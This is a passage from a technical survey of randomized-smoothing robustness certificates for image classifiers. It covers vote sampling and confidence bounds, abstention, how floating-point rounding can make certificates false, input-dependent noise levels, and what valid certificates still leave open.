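Uniform noise shows why it helps. With γ = 2 and an attack of ℓ1 size 2, the worst case without the range limit is a change of 2 to a single value, which leaves the original and shifted cubes sharing half their volume. Within the permitted range, no value can change by more than 1, so the attacker has to spread the change over at least two values, and the cubes share at least 0.75² ≈ 56% of their volume. The pA required for a certificate falls from 100%, which sampling can never establish, to about 94%.

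The masks of Lyu and colleagues also use the structure of each picture, leaving an ℓ∞ attacker fewer pixels to exploit, but they improved results only slightly on ImageNet.

Another way is to measure more about the network. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses both the top class's probability and its gradient. The half-space classifier, which is the worst case for Gaussian noise, also has the steepest gradient that a given pA allows, a slope of 0.28 at pA = 0.8 and σ = 1. If the measured slope is lower, the base classifier cannot be a half-space, and the certified radius is larger. This is an ℓ2 certificate, so it does not remove the √d, but it shows that limits based on pA alone no longer apply when the defender knows more.

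Lee and colleagues measured how much such knowledge could help on black-and-white MNIST digits. They tried every change to one or two pixels to find their smoothed classifier's exact worst-case accuracy. With one pixel changed, it was 95.4%, and their certificate proved 92.1%. With two, the figures were 92.6% and 77.4%. Exhaustive search is impossible for larger attacks, but they could compute the exact worst case at any radius for one kind of decision tree, which uses each input at most once.

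*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the network near each picture with a linear approximation and calculates how the noise passes through it, which takes far less computation than sampling. With Laplace noise on CIFAR-10, the paper reports a certified accuracy of 84.3% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, where the bound of Teng and colleagues certifies 7.1%. On ImageNet, it reports 70.5% and 48.1% at the same two radii. The paper describes its certificates as statistically sound, but a proof about the approximation applies to the network only if the difference between them has a proven bound. That difference may be large, since a deep network is not linear and noisy copies can lie far from the original picture.

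## Which assumptions does a certificate for a deep network rest on?

The theorems about noise hold for any base classifier, but they assume that the defender knows the probabilities pA and pB, adds exact Gaussian noise, and uses the same noise level for every picture. A real program estimates the probabilities from samples and computes with rounded numbers. Sampling makes certificates slow to compute and leaves a small chance of error that the defender can control. Rounding can make a certificate false no matter how many samples the defender takes.

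### Estimating the votes

PixelDP averages the scores from n runs of the network. Lecuyer and colleagues then apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. With K classes and confidence η, every expected score lies within

√( ln(2K/(1 − η)) / 2n )

of its measured average. For ten classes, 300 runs and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.10. Even if every run gives the top class a score of 1, the certificate has to assume 0.90 for that class and 0.10 for the runner-up. PixelDP's formula then certifies 0.39σ, well below its ceiling of 0.57σ. Radii close to the ceiling, such as the 0.14 that the L = 0.1 network reached on most MNIST digits, would take about 20,000 runs under this inequality. Lecuyer and colleagues also allow another inequality, the empirical Bernstein bound, which gives a narrower margin when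 the scores hardly vary between runs.

Li and colleagues count votes, so they can use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from the exact distribution of the vote count. If all 300 votes go to one class and each of the two limits is allowed a 2.5% chance of failing, the lower limit on pA is 0.988 instead of 0.90.

They work at 95% confidence and multiply each certified accuracy by 0.95 to allow for false certificates. The intervals guarantee that a picture that is not robust at a given radius has at most a 5% chance of being certified at that radius, but the correction is valid only if at most 5% of the certificates are false. If a classifier is truly robust on 15.8% of the test pictures, false certificates among the other 84.2% could add 4.2 points and raise the measured share to 20%. Multiplying by 0.95 lowers it only to 19%. The correction is sufficient on average when the measured share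 is above about 51%, as it was for the MNIST result with σ = 0.7.

Cohen and colleagues nearly eliminate this problem by setting the failure probability τ to 0.1%. On 500 test pictures, the expected number of false certificates is then at most one half. Their procedure runs the network on 100 noisy copies of a picture to find the most common class, discards those votes, and counts how often the network predicts that class on 100,000 new copies. The lower confidence limit on that class's share of the new votes serves as pA, and 1 − pA serves as pB. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains, returning neither a label nor a radius.

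The new votes are necessary because the winner of a small poll usually leads partly by chance, so the first votes would overstate pA. If the first stage picks the wrong class, the defender loses a certificate but is very unlikely to get a false one, because that class would have to win more than half of the new votes. Setting pB to 1 − pA also reduces the radius. If pA is 0.6 and the runner-up has only 0.3, it falls from 0.39σ to 0.25σ.

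When all n votes go to one class, the lower bound on pA is τ^(1/n) and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(τ^(1/n)). The table shows how slowly the radius grows with n for τ = 0.1%. Its times are scaled from the 110 seconds that 100,000 votes took on an ImageNet image.

| Unanimous votes | Largest certified radius | Time per ImageNet picture |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.1 seconds |
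| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 11 seconds |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 110 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 18 minutes |

Certifying a radius of 5σ would take 24 million unanimous votes, or more than seven hours for one picture. These limits apply even to a network that labels every picture "frog", whose true radius is infinite. With 100,000 votes, lowering the failure probability τ from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

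The number of votes therefore affects comparisons between papers, especially at large radii. A picture can be certified to a radius of 3σ with up to about 100 dissenting votes out of 100,000, but only 3 out of 10,000. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies of each ImageNet picture for their diffusion denoiser, so their results at large radii would probably have been somewhat better with the 100,000 that Cohen and colleagues used.

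Certifying a large test set in full takes too long for most researchers. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 picture, or about 42 hours per noise level for the whole test set of 10,000. All 50,000 ImageNet test pictures would have taken 64 days. PixelDP's certificates took only 0.42 seconds each on CIFAR-10, mostly because they used about 300 runs instead of 100,000. With the tight formula and τ = 0.1%, 300 unanimous votes would already certify a radius of 2.0σ.

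### Abstention, and how an attacker can cause it

An operator who needs only the label can use far fewer runs. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues compares the two leading classes and returns the winner only if its lead would be very unlikely were the two equally probable. When 100 votes split between two classes, the winner needs at least 67 at τ = 0.1%. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, and 65% of the predictions were correct. The procedure abstained on 12% of the images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

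These rates are for unaltered pictures. Within the certified radius, the theorem guarantees that the original class stays ahead, but near the edge its lead can be tiny. For example, a picture with pA = 0.90 and σ = 0.5 has a certified radius of 0.64. With the worst-case base classifier, a perturbation of length 0.42 lowers the original class's share to 67%, and a prediction from 100 votes then abstains about half the time. With 10,000 votes, an attacker needs a perturbation of length about 0.62 to cause the same abstention rate. Cohen and colleagues note that a defender could instead certify the smaller radius within which the winner keeps a chosen margin.

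An operator may also decide to act only on certified predictions, as Lecuyer and colleagues suggest. The system receives the picture after any attack, so it computes the certificate around x + v rather than x. If the certified radius around x + v is at least as long as v, the original picture lies within it and has the same label. But an attack of length r can reduce the certified radius by up to r, so the original picture needs a radius of 2r to guarantee that the attacked one keeps a radius of r.

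The ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.50, for example, has a certified accuracy of 46% at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. Under attacks of length 0.5, it still labels at least 46% of the pictures correctly, but the operator can count on a certificate that proves this for only 37%.

Attackers can also exploit the failure probability τ. Lecuyer and colleagues note that an attacker can raise the chance of a false certificate by submitting the same picture many times or by gaining control of the random numbers. At 95% confidence (τ = 5%), 14 submissions may be enough for a better than even chance of at least one false certificate. At τ = 0.1%, it would take about 690.

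### How rounding can make a certificate false

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so they can represent small numbers more finely than large ones. A computer that keeps three digits can store 0.00456, but it can't reach that value by adding noise to a pixel with brightness 0.823. Noise of −0.818 gives 0.005 and noise of −0.819 gives 0.004, with no storable noise value in between. It can reach 0.00456 from a black pixel, whose brightness is 0, by adding noise of 0.00456. The last digits of a noisy value can therefore reveal the original pixel's brightness, even when the noise is far larger than the difference between the two pixels.

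*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a one-line base classifier that exploits floating-point rounding. It subtracts 210/255 from a noisy pixel value, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result equals the starting value. When the original brightness is 210/255, the two are practically always equal. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, the standard procedure then certifies a radius of 1.9. This certificate is false, because a black pixel is only 0.82 away and its smoothed label is class 0: with noise added to it, the classifier returns class 1 46% of the time. Taking more votes would increase the certified radius.

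The proof assumes that the noise distributions around x and x + v overlap. They do in exact arithmetic, but after rounding each becomes a set of separate points, and the two sets can be almost completely different. Voráček and Hein found that for most brightness levels at σ = 1, at least 1% of the noisy values could not have come from a suitably chosen level at most 2/255 away. This difference is small for one pixel value, but a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of them. If half can be changed to such a level, the chance that a noisy copy of the original could also be a noisy copy of the altered picture is at most 0.99^1536, or about two in ten million.

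Voráček and Hein used this effect to build a classifier for CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged into two. The standard procedure gives it 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 3, but each of these pictures has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They also describe how a dishonest company could pass an official robustness test by using an ordinary network for most pictures and switching to the special classifier near a known test set.

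These classifiers were designed to fail, but Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked classifiers that were not. They tested several kinds of certificate on MNIST by searching for adversarial examples at or just inside the certified radius. They report success rates of up to 21% against randomized smoothing with τ = 0.1%.

That figure probably overstates the problem. An attack counted as successful if theperturbation's computed length did not exceed the computed radius, and the computed length is itself rounded. When Jin and colleagues also tested linear classifiers with a stricter rule, which required a guaranteed upper bound on the true length to be within the radius, the highest success rate fell from 23% to 0.16%. They did not apply the stricter test to neural networks.

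Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius is not safe in general, because the rounding error depends on the data and on the number of operations. They constructed a linear classifier whose radius is wrong by as much as 1,000. They propose interval arithmetic instead, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounds the limits outwards at every step, and reports the lower limit of the radius. Their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded against radii computed this way. They did not demonstrate the method for smoothed networks.

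Voráček and Hein designed a repair for smoothing that relies on image files storing each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. They define a new base classifier that rounds every noisy value to a whole number before passing the image to the network. The theorem applies to this classifier as it does to any other. After rounding, a noisy pixel can take only a limited number of values, and a program can calculate the probability of each one to any precision. The program uses random 64-bit integers to draw the rounded value directly from these probabilities, instead of adding noise and then rounding.

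The method doesn't rely on the usual software for generating Gaussian noise, which introduces rounding errors. Voráček and Hein found no attack that exploits those errors, but they cite Mironov, who broke the guarantees of differential privacy in 2012 by exploiting the way software generated Laplace noise. The method's only remaining assumption is a source of fair coin tosses. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture, the probability that any value deviates from the intended distribution is less than four in a million.

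On trained networks, the certified accuracies of the repaired and standard procedures differed by at most 0.4 percentage points across 500 CIFAR-10 pictures. This suggests that rounding has not noticeably inflated published results for ordinary networks, though Voráček and Hein caution that the lack of a counterexample is not a proof. On their one-pixel example, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6 instead of 1.9, which is consistent with the adversarial example at distance 0.82.

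It is also nearly as fast if the program draws one set of 100,000 noise samples and reuses it for every picture. A CIFAR-10 certificate then takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, compared with 31.7 seconds with new noise each time. Reuse is valid for a test set chosen in advance, but it would be risky in a system under attack, because an attacker who learned the stored noise could look for a picture on which those samples give a wrong result.

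Rounding inside the network does not invalidate the certificate, because the theorem allows any base classifier and the rounding is part of f. But f has to classify each noisy copy independently of the others. Voráček and Hein mention a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and the other class afterwards. A certificate computed from the early calls would not hold after the switch. The same problem arises with any network that keeps adapting to the images it receives.

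### One noise level for every picture

A certificate may not hold for a system that chooses σ separately for each picture, because it only covers the classifier with the σ used to compute it. Some pictures remain recognisable under more noise than others, so a system might certify each picture at several noise levels and keep the largest radius. Suppose that σ = 1.00 gives x the label "cat" with a radius of 1.2. The classifier with σ = 1.00 then labels every picture within 1.2 of x "cat". But when the system receives a nearby picture x + v, it may select σ = 0.25, and the certificate does not cover the classifier with that σ.

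If σ depends on the input, the noise around two pictures can differ in width as well as position, and in high dimensions a small difference in width is enough to make the two noise distributions overlap little. At σ = 0.25, noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture x lie about 13.86 from it, with a standard deviation of 0.18. At σ = 0.26, they lie about 14.41 away. Suppose a base classifier returns "blue" within 14.13 of x and "red" everywhere else. At σ = 0.25, it labels about 94% of the noisy copies blue, and the usual formula certifies a radius of 0.39. At σ = 0.26, it labels only 7% blue. If a tiny perturbation makes the system switch from 0.25 to 0.26, the label changes well inside the supposedly certified radius.

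A proof is still possible if σ changes slowly enough. In d dimensions, the noisy copies lie about σ√d from the picture, and this distance has a standard deviation of about 0.7σ. Increasing σ by a fraction t moves the copies outwards by tσ√d. For the noisy copies at the two noise levels to keep overlapping, t has to be well below 1/√d, which is 1.8% for CIFAR-10 and 0.26% for ImageNet. σ can therefore change gradually across picture space, but it has to stay almost constant within each certified radius, and the certificate has to account for the remaining variation.

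The adaptive method of Lyu and colleagues avoids this problem because its second step adapts to the first step's noisy output instead of to the picture.

### The cost of assuming nothing about the network

PixelDP's ImageNet networks were far more accurate under attack than their certificates guaranteed, and part of that gap comes from PixelDP's formula. With the noise of the L = 0.1 network, the tight formula would certify a radius of 0.5 for any picture on which 97.6% of the votes agree, whereas PixelDP's formula certifies nothing at that radius.

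Even with the tight formula and a perfect attack, a gap can remain between the certified radius and the smallest successful attack. The certificate is calculated for the worst-case classifier, a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the attack direction, and a trained network may be nothing like one. Even if the network's decision boundary is nearly flat, it is perpendicular to only one direction.

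*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* enlarges the radius by using a measured gradient to rule out the half-space. In the best case, the gradient at x is zero, and the worst base classifier is a slab, where the winning class lies between two parallel planes equally far from x on either side. For pA = 0.8, the planes are 1.28σ from x, and an attacker needs a perturbation of 1.27σ to produce a tie, compared with 0.84σ for the half-space.

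Gradient information can increase the certified radius most for uncertain predictions. With two classes and zero slope, the radius rises from 0.25σ to 0.68σ at pA = 0.6, but only from 2.33σ to 2.58σ at pA = 0.99.

The slope must also be estimated from samples, which is harder than counting votes because the gradient has as many components as the picture. A simple estimate adds up the noise from all the runs that returned the winning class, then divides by σ² and by the total number of runs. For an ImageNet picture with pA = 0.8 and 100,000 runs, the sampling error in this vector has a typical length of 1.1/σ, about four times the steepest possible slope of 0.28/σ. The defender can estimate the squared slope much more accurately by taking the inner product of two independent gradient estimates, because their errors tend to cancel. The certificate then needs an upper confidence limit on the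 squared slope.

### What a true certificate leaves open

A certified label can still be wrong. When Lecuyer and colleagues required a radius of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, their network certified more than 60% of its predictions, and 93.9% of those were correct.

A certificate also doesn't cover harmless-looking changes that are large in the chosen norm. Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture is black on the left half and white on the right. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel changes 96 values from one extreme to the other, an ℓ2 distance of 9.8. Brightening every value by 5 levels out of 255 gives a distance of 1.09. Both distances exceed the radius of most CIFAR-10 certificates, although neither change would confuse a person. The network may well classify both changed pictures correctly, but the certificate provides no evidence that it does. Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks don't fit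 any norm bound.

Smoothing can also affect some classes more than others. Suppose a base classifier assigns one class to every point within a distance of 13 from some CIFAR-10 picture and another class to everything outside. An attacker who starts at the centre needs an enormous perturbation, of length 13, to change the unsmoothed label. But at σ = 0.25, nearly all noisy copies of even the central picture lie more than 13 away from it. The smoothed classifier therefore assigns the outer class to every picture, including those within that distance, and certifies a large radius for them because the votes are almost unanimous.

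Training on noisy pictures counteracts this by teaching the network to assign distant noisy copies to the right class. A real network is therefore unlikely to lose a class so completely. But noise does more harm to classes that occupy small or narrow regions, and certified accuracy is an average over all classes. In a test set with ten equally common classes, a classifier could have a certified accuracy of 60% while certifying no pictures from one class and two thirds of the pictures from each of the others.
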